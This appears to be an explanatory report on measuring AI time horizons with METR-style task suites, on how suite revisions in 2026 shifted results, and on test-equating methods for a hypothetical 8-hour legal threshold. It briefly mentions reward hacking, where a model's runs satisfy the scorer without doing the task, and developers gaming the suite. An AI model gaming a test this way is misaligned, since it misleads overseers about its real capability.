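# Keeping AI time-horizon measurements comparable when a regulator changes its task suite

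## What is an AI time horizon, and why would an official task suite have to change?

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The usual probability is 50%, so a model with a time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a professional two hours. The measure comes from the research non-profit METR, whose paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare models released since 2019.

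Most AI tests report the share of questions a model gets right. That percentage is hard to interpret outside the test, and it stops rising once models get nearly everything right. Human working time is easier to picture and covers a very wide range. Kwa and colleagues plotted GPT-2, a 2019 model with a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, a 2025 model with a time horizon of 110 minutes, on one chart.

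The same qualities make the time horizon attractive as a legal threshold. A legislature could decide that developers owe certain duties once a model's time horizon passes a set number of hours. But the measurement depends on the collection of tasks used, called a suite, and suites become outdated. A regulator would have to replace its tasks from time to time, and the same model could then get a different result.

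### How the measurement works

METR's first suite held 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the test-taker picks which of four file names belongs to a shell script, which takes a person about 3 seconds. In another, which takes just under an hour, the test-taker writes a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors.

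Each task then needs a human completion time. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, compared with two and a half for an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks in METR's second suite, timed attempts were missing or unusable, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) shows that errors in these times carry through to the time horizons.

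Next the model attempts the same tasks inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. METR now makes six independent runs per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and an automatic scorer marks them. Each run counts as a pass or a fail, and if a task has a graded score, METR sets a passing threshold meant to represent human performance. Staff also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scorer without doing the task.

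The last step is to fit a curve through the passes and fails. Kwa and colleagues use this formula:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and equals one half when x is zero. If a task is exactly as long as the time horizon, log h − log t is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success. The slope β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fit estimates both h and β separately for each model. With base-2 logarithms, log h − log t counts doublings of task length. When fitting, METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one problem do not count as twenty separate problems.

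METR's time horizons for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as relayed by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The 50% figure gives h, 137 minutes, and the two together give the slope β. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. The 50% horizon is 5.48 times the 80% horizon, or 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.386 / 2.45, about 0.565. An 8-hour (480-minute) task is 3.5 times as long as h, or 1.81 doublings beyond it, so x is 0.565 × (−1.81) = −1.02. On this curve, GPT-5's probability of success on the task is 1/(1 + e^1.02) = 1/(1 + 2.77), or about 26%.

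The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. It is also the less reliable of the two, though a legislator who cares about dependable performance might prefer it. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa pointed out that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit the top and the bottom of the success range separately. If a model improves on hard tasks, the fitted slope can flatten and lower the 80% horizon, which could bring the model below a limit defined by that horizon.

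The 50% horizon also depends on the choice of curve, though less. For recent models, reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). So a law that used time horizons would have to specify the curve as well as the number of hours. Kwa estimated that measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, more than METR's whole suite contained.

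### What the number does not mean

An eight-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human eight hours. The most common misreading is that the model can work alone for eight hours. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and the measurement ignores how long the agents take. Repeating a task does not make it longer, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

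A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% time horizon. METR broke down GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the range around its horizon. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes humans is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model, and a 50% horizon depends a good deal on which tasks of each length the suite contains.

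The human times in the definition also come from people with no prior knowledge of the project, working on self-contained tasks. When Kwa and colleagues tried a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about 27 to 96 minutes.

A time horizon also depends on the kind of work in the suite. In a note for METR, Kwa estimates that time horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian build this dependence into their formal definition. For a given distribution of tasks, their success curve gives the model's average success rate at each task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve reaches a chosen probability. Changing the distribution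 therefore changes the quantity being estimated.

### Why a suite wears out

The most visible reason to change a task suite is that models get too good for it. Finding the task length at which a model's success rate falls through 50% requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it solves, which the newsletter Understanding AI describes as bracketing the model's capabilities. METR had few tasks at the lengths the best models had reached. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks in the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the second suite, raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228 in total, but none was longer than 30 hours.

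In early 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributed the wide interval to a nearly saturated task suite and declined to take the estimate literally. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

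With the slope from the GPT-5 example, a model with a 16-hour time horizon would succeed on 64% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour time horizon on 76%. Across 31 such tasks, that is about 20 successes versus 23. Chance in the choice of tasks can easily move the count by two or three, so a doubling of the time horizon would be hard to distinguish from chance.

METR again responded by building longer tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new time-horizon plot includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work.

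How often a task suite has to change depends on the pace of progress. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America puts the doubling time at four months. Suppose a suite can reliably measure time horizons of up to 16 hours and the best model's is 4 hours. The best model would reach the suite's limit after two doublings, which would take 14 months at the slower pace and 8 months at the faster one.

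Tasks also leak, and once a task and its solution are public, they can end up in the text used to train the next model, which may then pass the task from memory. Partly for this reason, METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private and requires hosting companies not to retain data from them. These measures do not protect everything. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* observed that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could train on those topics and raise its model's result, perhaps without intending to.

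Kwa's note for METR describes a harder version of the problem. Developers train models extensively by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, and an automatically scored suite consists of such tasks. Models may therefore improve faster on the suite than on the work it is supposed to represent, even if no task leaks. New tasks of the same type would not fix this, which is one argument for changing the mix of task types as well as the individual tasks.

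A suite may also have to change because some of its tasks are flawed. Some turn out to be impossible as written, and others have scorers that reject good answers or accept bad ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* noted that version 1.1 of METR's suite dropped several flawed tasks. Such flaws distort scores more as models improve. If three of 31 long tasks are impossible, a model that would fail half of the set anyway is hardly affected, but a model that solves every solvable task scores only 90%, and all of its failures are due to faults in the test. A regulator that found such tasks could hardly keep using them to decide who has legal duties.

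### A hypothetical line at eight hours

This report uses a hypothetical law as its running example. The law imposes duties on the developer of any model whose 50% time horizon is 8 hours or more. Under this law, a regulator measures time horizons with an official task suite, and every year it adds some tasks, changes some and retires others.

This regulator would still have reason to change its task suite, even though it only has to decide which side of 8 hours a model is on. A fixed line does remove much of the pressure to keep adding longer tasks as the best models improve, since the regulator, unlike METR, doesn't need to know whether the most capable model stands at 30 hours or at 100. But developers would have most reason to train towards the tasks near the line, and people will find flaws in those tasks as in any others. The regulator would also need tasks well above 8 hours, because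 placing an upper bound on the time horizon of a model just over the line requires tasks that the model mostly fails.

When the tasks change, the results can change too. Kwa and colleagues explain that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models, so a suite that happens to contain the easier ones gives every model a longer time horizon. For that reason, they trust the trend over the years more than the figure for any single model, but a legal threshold relies on the single-model figure.

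Suppose last year's suite put a model at 7 hours, below the statute's 8-hour threshold. This year's tasks have the same recorded human times but are slightly easier for AI, which raises every result by 0.3 doublings, a factor of about 1.23. The unchanged model now measures 8.6 hours, so its developer has duties it did not have last year. If the new tasks had been slightly harder for AI, a model above the threshold could have fallen below it and no longer been covered by the law. The threshold is still 8 hours, but 8 hours on the new suite represents a different level of difficulty than on the old one.

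## How far have published time horizons moved when only the test changed?

METR changed how it measures time horizons three times in 2026. In January it introduced version 1.1 of its suite together with new test software, in March it corrected an error in its curve-fitting, and in November it added much longer tasks. The January and March changes are close to natural experiments because METR recalculated results for unchanged models, so any movement in those results came from the tasks, the software, the fitting method or chance. The results for four of the seven models in METR's January comparison moved by more than the 0.3 doublings in the eight-hour example.

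### The January 2026 revision

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 of those it kept, taking the suite from 170 tasks in version 1.0 to 228 in version 1.1. The new tasks all came from HCAST, an existing collection of software tasks, and had passed METR's quality checks only after the first time-horizon paper. Most of the tasks that METR removed or altered had confusing descriptions, faulty scorers or openings for reward hacking. That leaves 102 tasks unchanged, which is 60% of the old suite and 45% of the new one.

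The revision made estimates for strong models more precise. With more than twice as many tasks of 8 hours or more, the upper end of the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

METR re-tested 14 of the 33 models that had version 1.0 results. Its announcement lists old and new 50% time horizons for seven of them, in minutes:

| Model | Released | Version 1.0 (interval) | Version 1.1 (interval) | Change | Change in doublings |
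|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% | +0.10 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% | +0.23 |
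| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% | +0.15 |

Measured time horizons fell for both 2023 models and rose for all five 2025 models. The 2025 models' horizons rose by an average of 0.3 doublings, the same as the shift in the eight-hour example, but the individual rises ranged from 0.10 to 0.63. Dividing every new result by 1.23, the factor equal to 0.3 doublings, would not recover the old results. GPT-5 would still be 26% above its version 1.0 result and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 13% below, while the two GPT-4 results would fall further below their old values.

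Comparisons between models also changed. The November 2023 GPT-4 had a time horizon of 8.5 minutes on version 1.0, well above the 5.4 minutes of its March predecessor, but the two are nearly equal on version 1.1.

Under the hypothetical eight-hour law, a revision like this would affect developers very differently. If a model that measured 6 hours on the old suite moved as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, it would measure 6.4 hours on the new one and nothing would change for its developer. If it moved as GPT-5 did, it would measure 9.3 hours and its developer would have new legal duties.

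METR offers the reassurance that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. The November 2023 GPT-4 is an exception, since its new estimate of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower bound of 4.0. For the other models, lying within the old interval is a lenient check. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly redrawing task families, tasks and runs at random, so they indicate how far a result could move with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 102 identical tasks, so their results ought to agree more closely than those of two unrelated suites. METR makes the same point about the doubling time, noting that the suites overlap substantially.

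### Faster progress or different tasks?

Version 1.1 gave lower results for old models and higher results for new ones, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on version 1.0 to 131 days on version 1.1. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. A small part of the difference may come from the choice of models, because METR fitted the version 1.1 trend to fewer of them. But the gap between individual models also grew. The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 54 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on version 1.0 and 91 times on version 1.1, although neither model had changed.

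Some readers took the revision as news about AI. The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* said the most relevant news for people who follow AI was that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster".

A regulator could make the same mistake when planning ahead. Suppose that in late 2025 it wanted to estimate when the best model would reach 8 hours, starting from Claude Opus 4.5. Version 1.0's estimate of 289 minutes and a doubling time of 165 days give about four months. Version 1.1's 320 minutes and 131 days give about two and a half months. The change of test alone shortens the estimated time left to prepare by more than a third.

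METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from "a slightly different distribution of difficulty", because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. Weak models' time horizons would fall if the added short tasks were unusually hard for AI given their length, and strong models' would rise if the added long tasks were unusually easy. Together, these effects would produce the pattern in the table, but METR's announcement has no breakdown that would confirm them.

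METR also revised the recorded human times for 26 tasks, which could have contributed to the change. The fitted curve depends only on the ratio between a task's recorded time and the model's time horizon, so doubling every recorded time would have doubled every time horizon, even with the same passes and fails.

METR considered the new suite an improvement and "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated". That choice makes sense for a research group that wants the best current estimate, but a regulator that did the same would in effect change its 8-hour limit without a legislative vote.

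### How much came from the test software?

In the same revision, METR replaced the software that runs the tests. It had used Vivaria, which it built in 2023, and moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Changing two things at once would normally make it impossible to tell their effects apart, so METR ran some models on the old tasks in both programs and some on the new tasks in both. These are the resulting 50% time horizons in minutes, with the headline version 1.1 result filled in for Claude Opus 4.5:

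| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

METR concludes that most of the January changes came from the tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share from the software. The two programs give nearly the same results on the new tasks. METR tested the March 2023 GPT-4 on the new tasks while still using Vivaria, because OpenAI was about to withdraw the model, so the software switch cannot have caused that model's 35% drop.

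On the old tasks, moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's time horizon by 35% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 34%. METR compared each model's scores task by task to see which differences were more than chance. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR attributes this to those models being somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of the prompts. The other three models showed no significant difference, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's extra 42 minutes may be largely chance. If so, repeating the test on identical tasks could move a result by 0.4 doublings.

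The effects of new tasks and new software can also partly cancel out. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose by 11% overall, but the change of software first lowered it by 7%, and the change of tasks within Inspect then raised it by 19%. For o3, the new tasks raised the time horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. A regulator that looked only at the overall change would underestimate how much the new tasks had raised the results for these two models.

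A regulator should change one thing at a time where possible. If it must replace both tasks and software in the same year, it can copy METR and run some models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. It would need more models than METR had, and enough repeated runs to separate a real software effect from chance.

### The same runs with a different fit

A published time horizon can also move when nobody runs a test at all. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected what its results page calls a regularization mistake. Regularization means adding a penalty to a fit in order to keep its parameters from taking extreme values. The curve-fitting was supposed to choose the time horizon h and slope β that made the observed passes and fails most probable. Instead, it chose the values that maximised

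C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well a curve accounts for the observed results. The second term penalises steep slopes, so every fitted curve came out slightly too flat.

Flattening a curve lengthens a strong model's time horizon and shortens a weak model's. Most of a strong model's results are successes on tasks shorter than its time horizon. These results fix the upper part of the curve, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, its curve reaches 50% at 5.0 hours with a slope of 0.60 and at 5.7 hours with a slope of 0.55. A weak model mostly fails, so its results on long tasks fix the lower part of its curve, and flattening moves the 50% point towards shorter tasks.

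According to METR's note on its modelling assumptions, the correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell 17%, from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. A model with a published result of 9 hours could have dropped to 7.2 hours, below the threshold in the eight-hour law, and its developer would then be freed from duties that had applied only because of an error in a formula.

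The January comparison predates the correction, so both of its columns contain the mistake. The mistake alone therefore cannot explain the changes between versions 1.0 and 1.1, though it may have distorted the two sets of results by different amounts.

Choosing between defensible statistical models is harder than correcting a mistake. METR's note compares its logistic curve with eleven alternatives. One gives every AI model the same slope. Another caps the chance of success at 99.5%, because even trivial tasks sometimes go wrong. Others use curves with thicker tails, or drop the assumption of a fixed shape and average the success rates of tasks of similar length.

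The choice among these alternatives changes Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Other models' horizons generally vary less, because Opus 4.6 was the closest to the suite's upper limit and had the fewest hard tasks to constrain its curve. Most of the alternatives shorten the 50% horizons of recent models. The largest reduction in METR's comparison, 35%, would lower a 12-hour horizon to 7.8 hours, just below the threshold.

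METR's note also describes an experiment in which better performance on short tasks lowers the 50% time horizon. Very short tasks strongly influence the logistic curve because it assigns almost no probability to failure on them. A few careless failures therefore flatten the fit and push the 50% point outwards. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. A developer that trained away careless mistakes could thus lower the model's 50% time horizon, possibly below a legal threshold, without making the model any less capable on long tasks.

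METR tested how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the remaining tasks and compared the predictions with the model's actual results on the omitted family. The logistic curve with one common slope for all models had the smallest errors on both of METR's measures. Several others, including METR's standard curve, were close behind. This is a decent argument for a common slope, which would also remove one way that a model's failures on easy tasks affect its 50% result. But small differences in prediction error don't identify one correct curve, so a regulator would still have to choose one and keep to it.

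Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1 without assuming, as METR's formula does, that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

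This may explain why the GPT-4 results were so unstable in January. They lie between 3 and 9 minutes, where tasks of quite different lengths are about equally difficult for AI, so a small change in task difficulty can move the 50% point by many minutes. If so, the 57% drop for the November 2023 GPT-4 may reflect a smaller shift in difficulty than a 57% drop would at 8 hours. At 8 hours, the relation between task length and difficulty is nearly straight, so a regulator could not dismiss a change of that size as an artifact of the scale.

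METR thinks the tasks matter more than any of these choices. In its note, METR calls the task distribution the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in both directions. For example, leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to about 7. The trend varies less than the individual results as long as the tasks stay the same. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. But when METR changed the tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%.

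### What METR did to connect the versions

Linking means putting the results of two test versions on the same scale. METR made linking possible by keeping most of the old tasks, re-testing 14 models and publishing the data for both versions. Its results page offered the version 1.0 and version 1.1 results separately, with a dated list of changes, so readers could tell which version a number came from.

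METR had no version 1.1 results for the oldest models, so for the long-term trend it joined version 1.0 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to version 1.1 results for later models. This trend, which METR calls "stitched", has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as on version 1.0 alone.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the stitched trend assumes that a minute on version 1.0 equals a minute on version 1.1. METR's results count against this assumption. The time horizons of the two oldest models in its before-and-after table fell by 35% and 57%. If those of the three earlier models would also have fallen, their version 1.0 results are too high for the version 1.1 scale.

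On version 1.0, the March 2023 GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, nine times GPT-3.5's 36 seconds. The stitched trend, which has its join between these two models, keeps 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 but uses 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, so GPT-4's lead shrinks to a factor of six. Progress now looks slower just before the join and faster after it, and METR did find that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well. The overall doubling time can stay the same because these two distortions change the fitted line's slope in opposite directions.

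A twofold error in a measured time horizon is tolerable in a chart covering seven years, but it can decide whether a model within 20% of a legal line falls above or below it. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is 9,600 times GPT-2's 2 seconds, or 13.2 doublings in about 81 months. If GPT-2's horizon on the new suite were only 1 second, there would be 14.2 doublings, and the doubling time between these two models would shorten from 6.1 months to 5.7.

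METR's announcement gives no formula for converting a version 1.0 result into a version 1.1 result. It also gives no comparison limited to the 102 unchanged tasks, which would have helped to separate the effect of changing the suite from luck in new runs. The curve-fitting does not connect the versions either, because METR fits each AI model separately and uses no common measure of how difficult a task is for AI. The 19 models without new results therefore have no official place on the new scale. A regulator would have to place such models on its new scale, because some might still be on the market.

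### The November 2026 suite

Kinniment and colleagues, who write in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", extended the suite well beyond version 1.1. Faisal (2026) reports secondhand in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizons of the best models double roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times behind these figures are estimates.

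The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, can't be compared directly with the earlier figures to tell whether progress has sped up. Version 1.1 gave 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024, so progress appears to have sped up relative to the first figure but slowed relative to the second. Both the models and the tasks had also changed by November. Separating the effects of these two changes would require results for the same models, over the same period, on both suites.

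The update also included tasks that a program cannot score. In one, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged the designs. None was good enough to use. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". These grades don't measure time, so they cannot by themselves show whether a model's time horizon is above or below 8 hours.

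If a regulator added tasks that are harder to check to its suite and gave them human completion times, time horizons would probably fall. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the checkable tasks in METR's original suite. The investor Ramez Naam, whose calculations Faisal summarises, used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80% time horizons on real work. He got about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, while extrapolating METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times as long. These gaps of about five doublings are far larger than anything in the January revision. They compare measurements with extrapolations, so they are a poor guide to the exact size of the effect, but they suggest that changing the type of work could matter much more than changing the tasks within one type.

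The longer tasks create a problem METR did not have in January. A work week is about 40 hours, and METR considers results above 16 hours on version 1.1 unreliable, so running GPT-6 Astra on the old suite would reveal little about how the two scales compare at its level. Models with time horizons well below 16 hours can give usable results on both suites. But in January the time horizons of weaker and stronger models moved in opposite directions, so a shift measured on weaker models may not apply to the strongest.

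## How can shared tasks and re-tested models connect two versions?

Every version of a task suite gives time horizons in hours of human work, but sharing a unit may not be enough to make two versions comparable. A regulator that changes its tasks may need to link the versions, as well as measure how long people take on the new tasks and fit the curve again.

The argument holds if the human times are accurate on both versions and both sets of tasks come from the same population. The statistical model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data helps to explain why. It splits a task's difficulty for AI into three parts:

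difficulty = f(log human time) + family deviation + task deviation

The function f gives the difficulty expected from a task's length. The family deviation is how much harder or easier a group of similar tasks is for AI than their length suggests, and the task deviation is the remaining difference for the individual task. Both deviations average zero across the whole population of tasks. If a regulator picked a very large number of tasks for each version at random from the same population, the deviations would cancel out, and an 8-hour time horizon would mean the same on both. Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, the manual of a program for analysing exams, accepts random selection of questions as a basis for linking, though it notes that random groups of people are more common.

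Real suites meet neither condition well. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take 8 hours or more and used estimates for the other 26, so a systematic error in the estimates would carry over to the time horizons. The population can also change, as METR thinks it did in January.

A regulator could draw every version's tasks from the same population by commissioning several years' tasks at once and assigning them to versions at random. Some versions would still be harder than others by chance, because similar tasks tend to be hard or easy together, and METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families. Suppose that results near 8 hours depend on 30 families, and that families of equally long tasks differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 2 doublings. The average difficulty of a suite would then have a standard deviation of 2/√30, or 0.37 doublings. Two suites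 would typically differ by 0.52 doublings, a factor of 1.4, which could raise a 6-hour result above 8 hours.

In exam research, identity equating means treating scores from two tests as interchangeable without adjusting them. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared it with 68 other methods on 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two shorter forms with some questions in common, worked out the true relation between the forms from all candidates' answers, and checked how closely each method recovered it from samples of candidates. At least one other method consistently beat identity equating, even though the two forms were random parts of the same exam. But the smallest samples had 50 candidates per form, whereas METR re-tested only 14 models in January, and an adjustment based on so few could be too noisy to help.

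### What equating requires

Testing organisations have dealt with changing tests for more than a century. During the First World War, the US Army used several forms of its Alpha intelligence test to prevent cheating, and its psychologists assigned questions at random to make the forms about equally hard. Equating, the strictest kind of linking, adjusts for any remaining differences in difficulty between such forms.

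*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) gives six conditions for equating two tests, following a list by Paul Holland and Neil Dorans. Both tests must measure the same ability, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. The conversion between them must be symmetric, fair to test-takers at every level of ability, and independent of which group supplied the data. Most of these conditions are hard to meet when one suite has much longer tasks than the other.

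A 40-hour task may depend on keeping to a plan and catching one's own early mistakes, which a one-hour task hardly tests, so the two suites may not measure quite the same ability. Test conditions are also hard to hold constant. Week-long tasks may need a higher limit on a model's computation, and if the regulator raises that limit for the whole suite, the conditions for the old tasks change too.

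The two versions won't be equally reliable, because the regulator adds long tasks to measure strong models more precisely. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) repeats old lore that people who expect to do badly should choose the less reliable test, because it gives them a better chance of a lucky score. A developer that could choose between the versions would have a similar incentive to pick the noisier one. Suppose a model's true time horizon is 10 hours, which is 0.32 doublings above a legal line of 8 hours. The model has a 14% chance of measuring below the line if the suite's standard error is 0.3 doublings, and a 34% chance if it is 0.8 doublings. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* calls equal reliability more of a convenience than a requirement, but that is hard to accept when a single result decides whether legal duties apply.

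Symmetry means that converting a result to the other scale and back returns the original number. Adding a fixed number of doublings is symmetric, but predicting by regression is not, because regression pulls predictions towards the average. Suppose the tested models average 2 hours on both versions, with the same spread and a correlation of 0.9. A model at 8 hours on the old version is two doublings above the average. Regression predicts that it will be 1.8 doublings above the average on the new version, or 7.0 hours. Converting that prediction back gives 6.1 hours. A regulator that used regression would therefore understate the time horizons of its strongest models with every conversion.

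The fairness condition, which specialists call equity, requires that test-takers have no reason to prefer one version over the other. The developer of a model with a 2-hour time horizon might well have no preference between version 1.1 and a suite with week-long tasks, but the developer of a model with a 30-hour horizon would, because METR considers version 1.1 results above 16 hours unreliable.

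The last condition is population invariance, which means that every group of test-takers yields the same conversion. In *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, Dorans and Holland (2000) point out that this condition can fail when two tests are not equatable, and they propose measures of how much the conversion differs between groups. METR's January revision would do badly on these measures, because results fell for the 2023 models and rose for the 2025 models.

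Moses calls the six conditions aspirational because even real exams don't meet them perfectly. A regulator can still link two suites that don't fully meet the conditions, but it cannot treat the linked results as fully interchangeable.

### Weaker kinds of linking

Moses and the National Research Council describe several weaker kinds of linking. The last column of this table gives a possible AI counterpart for each:

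| Kind | Tests it connects | What the result supports | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Forms of one test with the same specification | Interchangeable scores | New tasks of the same lengths and types |
| Vertical scaling | Tests of one subject at different levels | Measuring growth, without interchangeable scores | A suite with much longer tasks |
| Concordance | Different tests with similar content and uses, such as the SAT and ACT college admissions tests | Comparable scores for the group studied | Two organisations' software suites |
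| Projection | Any two tests that the same people took | One-way predictions | Predicting a time horizon from a cheap question-and-answer test |
| Moderation | Different tests with different groups of test-takers | Very general comparisons | Comparing time horizons with experts' grades for open-ended work |

In 1997, the US Congress asked the National Research Council whether a common scale could connect existing commercial and state school tests. Moses recounts that the council said no, because the tests differed too much in content, format, margins of error, uses and consequences. Linking could face the same problem if a legislature let each AI developer use its own preferred suite.

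California considered letting school districts choose among commercial tests and then linking the results to rate schools. According to the National Research Council, many people feared that districts would pick whichever test best matched their own teaching, since high scores could earn schools money. The state dropped the plan and chose a single test. If a regulator accepted several task suites, AI developers would have the same kind of choice, and their legal duties could depend on the results. That is a good reason for a regulator to run one official suite.

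### Tests of different levels

Even with one official suite, adding much longer tasks makes an update more like vertical scaling than equating. Schools use vertical scaling to follow pupils as they get older. An eighth-grade arithmetic test cannot replace a third-grade one, so tests for neighbouring grades share some questions. These shared questions link the tests in a chain from the lowest grade to the highest.

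Growth on such a scale depends on what the tests contain. Moses gives the example of dividing whole numbers. If schools teach this in grades 3 and 4, pupils in those grades improve at it more than pupils in grades 5 and 6, so two sensible choices of questions can give different rates of growth. Similarly, if AI developers train models mainly on day-long programming tasks one year, progress will look faster on a suite with many such tasks than on a more varied one.

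Moses quotes a description of vertical scales as a "ruler that bends". On many scales from the 1980s, the spread of scores shrank, which made weaker pupils appear to be catching up with stronger ones. Researchers never settled the cause, but they suspected early methods of fitting the statistical models, tests that measured several abilities at once, and unequal units along the scale. More recent scales have generally not had the problem, but Moses still concludes that scores from different levels are not interchangeable.

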